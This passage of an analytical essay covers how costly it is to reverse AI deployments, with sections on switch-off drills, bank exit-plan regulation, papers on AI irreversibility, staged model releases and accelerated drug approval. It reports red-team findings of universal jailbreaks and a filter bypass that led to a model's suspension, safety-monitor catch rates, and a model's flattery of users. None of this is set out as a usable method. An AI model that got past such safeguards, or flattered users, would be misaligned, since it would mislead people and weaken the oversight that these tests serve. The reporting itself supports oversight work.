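Some costs will be hard to determine even after a failure. EU financial firms must report major technology incidents to their supervisors. The law firm Pillsbury, summarising the supervisors' report on 2025, says the cost data were especially poor and about 15% of major incidents had no final report by the cutoff date. An organisation with no record of what its last outage cost should give a wide range for the next one.

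### Rehearsing a switch-off

A drill can replace some of these guesses with measurements. The insurer could block the model for one team on an ordinary working day and see how long the team takes to notice, who has to approve the fallback, how many claims people can sort by hand and what else stops working. If staff were expected to sort 400 claims a day but manage only 150, the table's figure for the cost of manual sorting is much too low. The insurer should correct it and recheck other estimates by the same people.

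Managers should take part in the drills, because engineers practising alone would learn how quickly they can cut off the model, but not how long the company would take to decide to do so. Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026), a summary of discussions at a financial-industry conference, calls for frequent drills that include senior management and go beyond a theoretical exercise.

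A one-day drill can't test everything. A backlog that is manageable on the first day may be overwhelming after a month, and staff can put up with almost any inconvenience for a day. The supplier is also still available to answer questions during a drill. The insurer could test the longer-term effects by having a few people work without the model for several weeks, although this costs more. Drills can also do harm, so the insurer should start with work that it can safely delay.

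Some plans reduce the cost of reversal by keeping the old service running during the changeover. This helps if the supplier is going out of business or the customer has found a better one, but not if the model itself is dangerous or a government has ordered it shut off immediately, as happened with Fable 5. An organisation that rehearses only an orderly changeover will underestimate the cost of a sudden shutdown.

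### Exit plans at banks

Financial regulators already require much of this. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers the technology that banks, insurers and similar firms buy from outside suppliers. For services that support critical functions, firms must be able to leave a supplier without disrupting their business, breaking other rules or harming the service their clients receive. The text, reproduced by Springlex (2022), requires exit plans to be comprehensive, documented, and "sufficiently tested and reviewed periodically". Firms must also identify alternatives and plan how to move their data. According to Orbiq's *DORA Exit Strategy & Exit Plan Template* (2026), a more detailed EU regulation requires a separate plan for each contract, based on plausible scenarios that include long and unexpected interruptions. Contracts must also oblige the supplier to keep providing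 the service during a transition period.

British supervisors are more explicit about estimating costs in advance. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, wants firms to start an exit plan before they outsource anything important. Its *SS2/21* tells them to estimate the plan's cost, staffing and timing as part of the decision to outsource. Firms should also define a successful exit in measurable terms, such as cost and time, then test the plan as soon as is practical and correct it afterwards. The PRA distinguishes planned exits from "stressed" ones, such as those forced by a supplier's sudden failure, and concentrates on stressed exits.

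The PRA's 2019 review of insurers found some good practices that would suit users of AI. Some insurers had worked out how many extra staff they would need to bring a service back in-house and where they would work. Others proposed to cooperate with competitors that used the same supplier. This is sensible because, if there is only one other supplier, it may be able to take on one insurer but not ten in the same week.

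The rules are good, but there is little public evidence on how the estimates compare with real exits. The available figures suggest that many exits would be difficult. According to the European Central Bank, the share of outsourced critical functions that banks would find difficult or impossible to move to another supplier rose from 80% to 82%. Of those functions, 95% would also be difficult or impossible to bring back in-house. These figures raise doubts about how many banks could leave a supplier without disruption, as DORA requires. They don't show that four-fifths of these functions are impossible to move, because the banks supplied the data themselves and "difficult" is a broad category. But if a bank plans a smooth six-month exit from a supplier it has registered as impossible to replace, either the plan or the register must be wrong.

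Supervisors have started to check firms' exit strategies. KPMG's *OSIs update for 2026* reports that DORA inspections in countries including Spain, Germany, Belgium and Greece look at these strategies and increasingly at whether firms' preparations work in practice. The consultancy Management Solutions says the ECB also plans to examine more closely how much banks depend on cloud companies and how well they could cope with an interruption. These checks would be much more useful to other industries if supervisors published how long each exit was planned to take and how long it took, even without naming the banks.

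### Proposals to measure irreversibility in AI

Two papers from May 2026 try to define irreversibility for AI in general. Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, call a decision irreversible if the expected cost of reversing it is large, whether physical, strategic, legal, financial or political. Their examples include using military force, shutting down critical infrastructure and releasing code that spreads by itself. They want to prevent AI systems from making such decisions, directly controlling critical resources, or expanding their own abilities without outside approval.

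Shu and Wei also propose a quantity called decision-energy density, which is the rate at which a system makes decisions, multiplied by their average impact and by the number of places where they take effect. Multiplying this by the share of decisions that take effect without any real chance of outside reversal gives the system's "control mass". The formula rightly accounts for how often a system makes decisions, since one that makes thousands of moderately important decisions a minute can matter more than one that makes a single big decision a week. But Shu and Wei give no unit for impact, so someone comparing a wrongly refused loan with an hour's power cut would have to invent one, and the result would depend on that choice.

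One of their results needs no such unit. If each action has a small, independent chance of causing an irreversible loss, the chance of at least one loss rises with the number of actions:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If each action independently has a one-in-a-million chance of causing such a loss, a system that takes a million actions has a 63% chance of causing at least one. This calculation is useful for an organisation that judges an AI system by its error rate alone. If instead the same rare situation triggers all the errors, the chance of any loss is lower, but many losses may come at once.

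Shu and Wei's main theorem, that humans will stay in control if the three restrictions are in force, is less convincing. They argue in the proof that the restrictions put an upper limit on an AI system's control mass, but they do not establish that this limit is lower than the control mass of the humans in charge. That conclusion rests mostly on the assumption that humans must authorise every irreversible action. The paper's four stated contributions are all theoretical and include no measurements of real systems.

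In *Metis AI*, Li (2026) treats irreversibility as a property of tasks. A task has "consequential irreversibility" if a digital action has legal, financial or other effects that spread through human institutions and nobody can undo. Li's examples include a judge publishing a sentence and a single keystroke that makes a $500 million trade. This definition is easy to apply but doesn't distinguish degrees of irreversibility. It counts both a trade and a course of chemotherapy as irreversible, even though a trader can often buy back what was sold, perhaps at a heavy loss, while a patient can't undo the treatment.

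Li draws on Arrow and Fisher to argue that AI systems built to maximise expected value will commit too early, because they treat each decision as a single calculation. This is a fair criticism of systems that consider only one step, but not of expected value itself. The OECD's forest example uses expected value throughout, and the government in it gets the right answer by including its later choice in the calculation. An AI system that plans several steps ahead could do the same.

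Neither paper gives a manager a way to tell which of two deployments would be harder to reverse. Shu and Wei's definition comes closer because it starts from the expected cost of reversal, and a drill can measure part of that. A developer could publish how long its last switch-off drill took, how many participating customers had a working replacement, and how long they took to switch to it.

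## Whether deploying in stages lowers the cost of reversal

In a staged deployment, an organisation tries to find a system's faults while the system is still easy to switch off. It releases the system first to a small group or for low-risk work, then to larger groups or for riskier work, and decides between stages whether to continue. Each decision point is called a gate, and the organisation should state what evidence is needed to pass it.

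Deploying in stages is attractive because nobody has to predict the faults in advance, but it lowers the cost of reversal only if a stage exposes the fault and somebody then stops the rollout. In the three AI releases described here, one from 2019 and two from 2026, the developer went ahead with every stage.

### GPT-2, one size at a time

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, but published only a version with 124 million. The company worried that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and produce spam in bulk. It published a version with 355 million weights in May and one with 774 million in August. On 5 November, almost nine months after the announcement, it published the full model.

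OpenAI used the time between GPT-2 releases to study misuse, partly by sharing the larger versions with outside researchers. Researchers at Cornell University found that readers rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, barely above the 6.72 for the version already public. A team at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text. It looked for misuse of the published versions and found no strong evidence of any.

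The lack of misuse was weak evidence, because people might have done more with a better model. The Cornell result was more useful because it measured how much difference releasing the full model would make. Even if OpenAI had kept that model private in November, the public would have had a close substitute, because two researchers from Brown University had trained and published a model of the same size in August, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

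At each stage of GPT-2's release, OpenAI could decline to publish the next model size, but it could not recall the weights it had already published. It also had no filters to test, because published weights come without them.

### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Anthropic began its staged release in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to sell to everyone. In the model's system card, which describes its abilities and risks, Anthropic said it withheld the model because of its large increase in capabilities. The restricted stage began on 7 April, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). About 50 organisations received the model to look for security flaws in their own software.

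By 2 June, partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was admitting about 150 more organisations to the project. This probably reduced the harm that later models could do. If a water company repaired a flaw in May, an attacker with a similar model could not use it in July. But the figure is how many flaws partners had found, not how many had been repaired, and Anthropic acknowledged that checking, reporting and repairing them had become the slow part of the work.

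Anthropic learned much less from the stage about whether it could safely offer such a model to the public. In the same announcement, it wrote that general release would need "highly robust safeguards" that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built. It released Fable 5 to the public one week later. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked on how quickly the company had changed its position. Dianne Na Penn, an Anthropic product executive, told Fortune (2026) that the company had become more confident in its guardrails.

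Anthropic may have finished the safeguards that week, or it may already have been close and worded the June announcement cautiously. None of these statements specifies a test the safeguards had to pass, so an outsider cannot tell what result would have led Anthropic to withhold Fable 5.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the partners were also using the model for cybersecurity tasks, which Fable 5's filters would later block. Two months of Glasswing could therefore reveal much about the model's capabilities but very little about whether the filters would work.

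Anthropic did test the filters in other ways. It had planned to refine new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model, according to the software vendor WaveSpeedAI, and it told Fortune that it had attacked the classifiers extensively before launch. Amazon's researchers still found the bypass that led to Fable 5's suspension. Amazon's cloud business had been a Glasswing partner from the start. If Anthropic had given the partners a few weeks with the filters switched on and asked them to find a way past, the same people might have found the bypass before the model's public release.

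Anthropic has continued to restrict access to Mythos models. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the latest version as available only to vetted organisations, with the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2. In October, Anthropic announced that Glasswing members would move into one tier of a standing programme for security professionals. For abilities that help both attackers and defenders, continued restricted access may be better than a stage that leads to general release, because Anthropic can keep the most dangerous uses restricted for as long as it likes.

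### Thirteen days with GPT-5.6

OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of companies on 26 June 2026, at the US government's request. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that there were around 20 companies and that the government had approved them. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had told the government which partners were taking part. OpenAI did not want such previews to become the long-term default, because they keep good tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. According to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026), Sam Altman wrote that the process wasn't "quite" optimal.

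General release followed on 9 July, 13 days later. When the preview began, OpenAI had told customers that it had no date for general release, so it could in principle have kept access limited. But it had also announced that it planned to release the models broadly within weeks.

OpenAI wanted to learn from the preview whether the safeguards limited misuse and whether honest users could still get their work done. Twenty companies are good testers of whether honest users can work, since a programmer whose harmless request keeps failing will complain. But they are poor testers of protection against misuse, because a vetted company has little reason to attack the filters and a good deal to lose if it tries. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* adds that the partners could also get versions with relaxed safeguards, but does not say how many used them. Work done with a relaxed version would reveal little about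 the filters the public got.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the latter of which accompanied the general release, suggest that the safeguards had the same design in both stages. The safeguards' measured performance also hardly changed. On a set of deliberately difficult cases, the monitoring system caught 81.6% of the cybersecurity violations according to the June card and 80.6% according to the July card.

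OpenAI learned more about misuse from people and programs assigned to attack the models. Before the preview, it spent 700,000 hours of chip time on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. The best one it found worked on 10% of a set of hacking tasks, and on none after OpenAI improved the safeguards. Four private companies began testing on 3 June, and OpenAI fixed everything they found before the general release.

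The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked on fixes for the ones AISI reported, and released the models even though AISI expected to find more like them.

Releasing GPT-5.6 despite repeated universal jailbreaks was not necessarily reckless. AISI's testers could see the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of its rules, which real attackers can't. OpenAI also expects some universal jailbreaks to exist for any model, so it relies on further measures, such as suspending accounts that show a pattern of misuse. And because GPT-5.6 is a hosted model, OpenAI could tighten the filters later. But if repeated universal jailbreaks were not enough to delay the release, OpenAI should state what would have been enough. In its public summary, OpenAI describes judging the safeguards sufficient but gives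 no limit on jailbreaks that would have forced it to wait.

A developer can also learn some of what a deployment stage would reveal without releasing the model. OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had the strongest GPT-5.6 model write a new last answer to each, and used an automatic grader to look for violations of its rules. OpenAI forecast, for example, that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers. When it checked the method on GPT-5.5, the forecasts were typically within a factor of 1.2 of the real rates.

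A developer can simulate a deployment by running a new model on past conversations, and if this reveals a problem, there is no release to reverse. However, the simulation can find only the kinds of problems its grader is designed to detect. A grader for flattery might have caught the problem with the GPT-4o update of April 2025. The people in the recorded conversations were also responding to the old model, so their messages don't show how they would respond to the new one.

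### Deploy, pilot or wait

Outside the AI companies, a deployment stage is usually a pilot. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) compares deploying AI fully now, running a pilot, and waiting, for a company that could adopt it. Tewari works at Omega Venture Partners, a venture capital firm that invests in AI and business software, and he discloses that the subject might affect the firm's investments. The paper is entirely theoretical, so anyone can check its results, but it has no data on real pilots.

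The model has two periods and uses these terms:

- *m*₀ is the quality of AI today, and *M* is its quality next period, which nobody knows yet. *μ* is the average value of *M*.
- *k*₀ is the company's skill at using AI.
- *A* is the importance of the work. One period's use of AI is worth *A* × skill × quality.
- *I* is the cost of full deployment, which the company can't recover.
- *δ* is the discount factor, which makes later money worth less than money today.
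- *ρ* is the share of AI's progress that a system installed now can use without a new installation.
- *d* is the skill gained by deploying, and *ℓ* the skill gained from a pilot that costs *p*.

The three choices are then worth

Deploy = *Ak*₀*m*₀ − *I* + *δA*(*k*₀ + *d*)[*m*₀ + *ρ*(*μ* − *m*₀)]

Wait = *δE*[max(*Ak*₀*M* − *I*, 0)]

Pilot = −*p* + *δE*[max(*A*(*k*₀ + *ℓ*)*M* − *I*, 0)]

A company that deploys now earns something in both periods but benefits from only part of the later progress. One that waits earns nothing at first, then sees how good AI has become and deploys only if doing so is profitable. The zero in the formula represents deciding not to deploy. A pilot works like waiting, except that the company pays *p* and makes its later decision with more skill.

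Suppose *A*, *k*₀, *m*₀ and *δ* are all 1, and full deployment costs 1.5. AI's quality next period is equally likely to be 1 or 3. The company learns nothing from deploying, while a pilot costs 0.1 and raises the company's skill by 0.2.

If the company waits, it deploys only if quality reaches 3, and then gains 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. This happens half the time, so waiting is worth 0.75. After a pilot, the same outcome is worth 3.6 − 1.5 = 2.1, so the pilot is worth half of that minus the 0.1 spent on it, or 0.95. Deploying now is worth 0.5 + *ρ*, where *ρ* is the share of later progress the system can use. If *ρ* is 20%, deploying now is worth 0.70 and the pilot is the best choice. Deploying now is better than the pilot only when *ρ* exceeds 45%.

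The table shows what happens when expectations about AI change, with the share kept at 20%.

| AI's quality next period | Deploy | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain to be 2 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 1 or 3, equal chances | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 2 or 4, equal chances | 0.90 | 2.00 | 1.50 |

The first two rows have the same average quality. Uncertainty adds quasi-option value to piloting and waiting, because the company can decline to deploy after bad news, but it adds nothing to deploying now. In the last row AI improves faster, yet deploying now gains little because the installed system can't use most of the improvement. Deploying now would beat the pilot only if the system could use more than 75% of the progress. So a company that expects AI to become much better soon can reasonably put off full deployment for that reason.

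A high *ρ* probably also makes reversal cheaper, although Tewari doesn't model that. If a company can swap in next year's model without rebuilding everything around it, it can usually swap out a faulty one the same way. Such a system may cost more to build, which Tewari's model also leaves out.

Tewari handles competition only crudely, by subtracting the customers a company loses by holding back. In the example, a loss of 0.25 would make piloting and deploying equally good. The model leaves out rivals' reactions to one another and harm to people outside the company.

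It also assumes that the company can abandon a pilot at no cost beyond *p*, which is its most serious omission. Suppose that ending the pilot would cost 0.5 because staff have reorganised their work around it. If AI's quality turns out to be 1, full deployment loses 0.3 even with the extra skill. The company would never choose that loss if it were starting afresh, but it deploys because stopping would lose more. The pilot is still worth 0.80 to the company, slightly more than waiting, but its result no longer affects whether the company deploys. If the deployment also harms other people, the company's own calculation gives it no reason to stop.

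### Whether the small stage catches the fault

In Tewari's model, the company learns how to use AI well, and it knows beforehand how much it will learn. Companies also run pilots to find out whether something is wrong. For that purpose, the value of a small stage depends mostly on how likely it is to reveal any fault.

Suppose a system has a fault with probability 0.2. Reversing costs 5 while only a few people use the system and 60 after full deployment. If *c* is the chance that the small stage catches an existing fault, the expected cost of reversal is

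0.2 × [5*c* + 60(1 − *c*)]

| Chance of catching a fault | Expected cost of reversal | Chance of a fault after a clean first stage |
|---|---|---|
| No small stage | 12 | 20% |
| 10% | 10.9 | 18% |
| 50% | 6.5 | 11% |
| 90% | 2.1 | 2% |

If the stage would catch a share *c* of faults, it saves 11*c* on average. If the delay and extra work cost 2 in the same units, the stage is worthwhile only when *c* is above about 18%.

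A weak stage can be worse than none. If a first stage that can catch only 10% of faults finds none, the chance of a fault is still 18%, so the company has learned almost nothing. If its managers take the result as proof of safety and dismiss the staff who previously did the work, reversing at full scale might cost 80 instead of 60. The expected cost would then be 14.5, compared with 12 without stages. CrowdStrike made a similar mistake when it trusted months of successful releases that could not have exposed its missing value.

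A stage that is good at catching one fault can be very poor at catching another. If a fault appears at random in one conversation out of 10,000, a company needs about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it once, and then somebody has to recognise it. If a fault appears only when someone attacks the system, more conversations don't help unless the group includes attackers. Some harm also takes time to develop. The people who mourned GPT-4o had used it for months, and the Polish doctors' results covered three months. A 13-day preview of GPT-5.6 could not have revealed either kind of change, however many companies took part.

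An organisation that deploys in stages should list the faults it fears and ask whether the people using the system at each stage would notice each fault before the stage ends. It needs another kind of test for the faults they would miss.

### Makena and accelerated drug approval

Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved some drugs before all the evidence is in. Its accelerated approval program, introduced largely in response to AIDS, lets a company sell a drug for a serious condition on early evidence, usually a measurement that probably predicts a real benefit to patients. The company must then run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw the drug if the trial fails.

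In February 2011 the FDA approved Makena, an injection for pregnant women who had given birth too early before. In a trial with 463 women, 37% of those who received the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those given a placebo. The FDA accepted this as a sign that the babies would be healthier and required a larger trial to confirm it.

The results of that trial, which enrolled about 1,700 women, came in 2019 and showed that the drug had not reduced early births or improved the babies' health. That October the FDA's advisers voted 9 to 7 for withdrawal. The agency's drug centre proposed withdrawal a year later, and the manufacturer asked for a hearing. At the hearing, in October 2022, the advisers voted 14 to 1 against leaving the drug on the market. The FDA ended the approval on 6 April 2023, 12 years after granting it and four years after the trial failed. Doctors could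 stop prescribing Makena in a day, so the decision took up nearly all of those four years.

Approval had also made the evidence harder to collect. Once American women could get Makena from their doctors, few would join a trial in which they might receive a placebo, so the researchers recruited most participants abroad, many of them in Russia and Ukraine. The drug's defenders then argued that the trial was inconclusive because these women were at lower risk than American patients. Some maternal-health groups added that withdrawal would take the only approved treatment from Black women, who have higher rates of premature birth. Their concern was real, but the drug had failed its only large trial.

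Makena is an extreme case, but overdue trials are common. In September 2022 the inspector general of the US health department counted 278 accelerated approvals since 1992. Of these, 104 had unfinished confirmatory trials, and 35 of the 104 had at least one trial past its original completion date. Between 2018 and 2021, the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion on 18 drugs with overdue trials. Some of these drugs may work well, and more patients would have died in the AIDS epidemic if they had been made to wait for final proof. The figures show only that companies had little reason to finish trials quickly once they were allowed to sell their drugs.

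In December 2022, Congress changed the law to let the FDA require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before approval. Companies must now report on their progress about every six months. Congress also replaced the old withdrawal procedure with a quicker one. The FDA first used it for the cancer drug Pepaxto, and took about seven months from proposal to final decision, compared with two and a half years for Makena. But the manufacturer had stopped selling Pepaxto in the United States in 2021, so the case doesn't show how fast the procedure would be for a drug patients were still taking.

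The rule about starting the trial first would suit AI well. A hospital that plans to extend a diagnostic system from one department to ten should begin its comparison while nine departments still work without the system, because once all ten have switched, it will have no department left to compare them with. The comparison also needs a deadline for results and a rule for what happens if they are late.

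### The case for gradual release

Developers have two main arguments for releasing models gradually instead of keeping them private until they are finished. One is that they learn things from real use that tests miss. OpenAI says it starts conservatively and improves its safeguards as it learns from experience. Real use has revealed some faults that tests missed, such as GPT-4o's flattery.

The other argument is that society needs time to adapt. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. If so, withholding such a model from everyone would leave defenders no better prepared when the other companies' models arrived. Comparable models may have arrived even sooner than Anthropic expected, since Zhipu's open model was reportedly close to Mythos Preview by September. Glasswing is the best example of this argument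 because its partners could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools.

Adapting to a model can also make its release harder to reverse. If an insurer reorganises its claims department around the model, withdrawal becomes expensive. Other adaptations, such as repairing software or learning to distrust convincing fakes, remain useful after the developer withdraws the model. Developers who promise that society will adjust to AI rarely distinguish between these two kinds of adaptation. A careful first stage would encourage people to repair software and learn to distrust fakes, while discouraging them from closing down the systems they used before.

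Critics object that each stage creates supporters for the next. The first users want to keep what they have, others want the same, and the developer's sales staff have customers waiting. Makena's defenders and GPT-4o's users fit this description. The GPT-5.6 preview is a milder example because OpenAI was promising a broad release before the partners had tested anything.

The risk that early users will oppose a reversal is a good reason to avoid stages without a real checkpoint. It doesn't justify releasing everything at once, which would create more such users sooner. The risk matters most when the company would otherwise not release the system at all. A company that would have rejected a risky system may agree to a pilot, and a year later the pilot's users may have become the system's strongest supporters. A stage can also produce opponents, as happened with Fable 5 when Amazon's researchers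 reported their bypass, but a vetted group of friendly partners is less likely to include them.

One remedy is to let access expire. If the partners' access ended after 60 days unless the developer made a fresh case for continuing, delay would no longer favour the people who want to go on. The developer would also have to tell the partners the end date at the start, so that they didn't build anything they couldn't do without. Another remedy is to give somebody outside the company the power to reverse a release. When the US government lifted its controls on Fable 5, it required Anthropic, among other conditions, to look for security risks and report malicious activity. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, reserved the right to restore the controls if the company failed to meet the conditions, according to Sobhan. This keeps reversal possible, although officials may also use the power too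 readily.

### What stages can do for each commitment

Stages work best for hosted models, because the developer can return to an earlier stage by reducing access. This advantage shrinks as customers build on the model, so the developer should look hardest for faults in the first weeks. It should also have people try to break the public safeguards before public release.

Releasing open weights in stages gives a developer more information before publication, but publication is still irreversible. A developer can host a model for six months, see how people misuse it, and decide whether to publish the weights. It can also let outside researchers fine-tune the model under supervision, much as OpenAI's own researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss. Both are better than publishing immediately. Publishing smaller versions first, as with GPT-2, is less cautious than it looks, because each version is permanent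 and may be useful to an attacker by itself.

When an organisation builds a model into its work, deploying in stages makes reversal easier only if the organisation can end a stage and return to its old way of working. An insurer with ten offices could let the model sort claims in one of them for six months. If the model failed, the insurer would have to repair only that office, and staff in the other nine would still know how to sort claims by hand. In exchange, it would forgo savings in those nine offices during the trial. If it dismissed the claims staff in every office on the first day in anticipation of those savings, the trial would be as hard to reverse as a full deployment.

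Computing contracts need the same two features: a right to cancel each stage separately, and another source of computing if the developer cancels. OpenAI and Oracle could drop the expansion at Abilene without losing the buildings already in use because the expansion was a separate decision. A developer that orders capacity in blocks, each with its own right to cancel, can stop after any of them. If it signs for the whole amount and only takes delivery in blocks, it is still committed to all of the payments. Keeping a second supplier ready also costs money, even in years when the developer doesn't use it.
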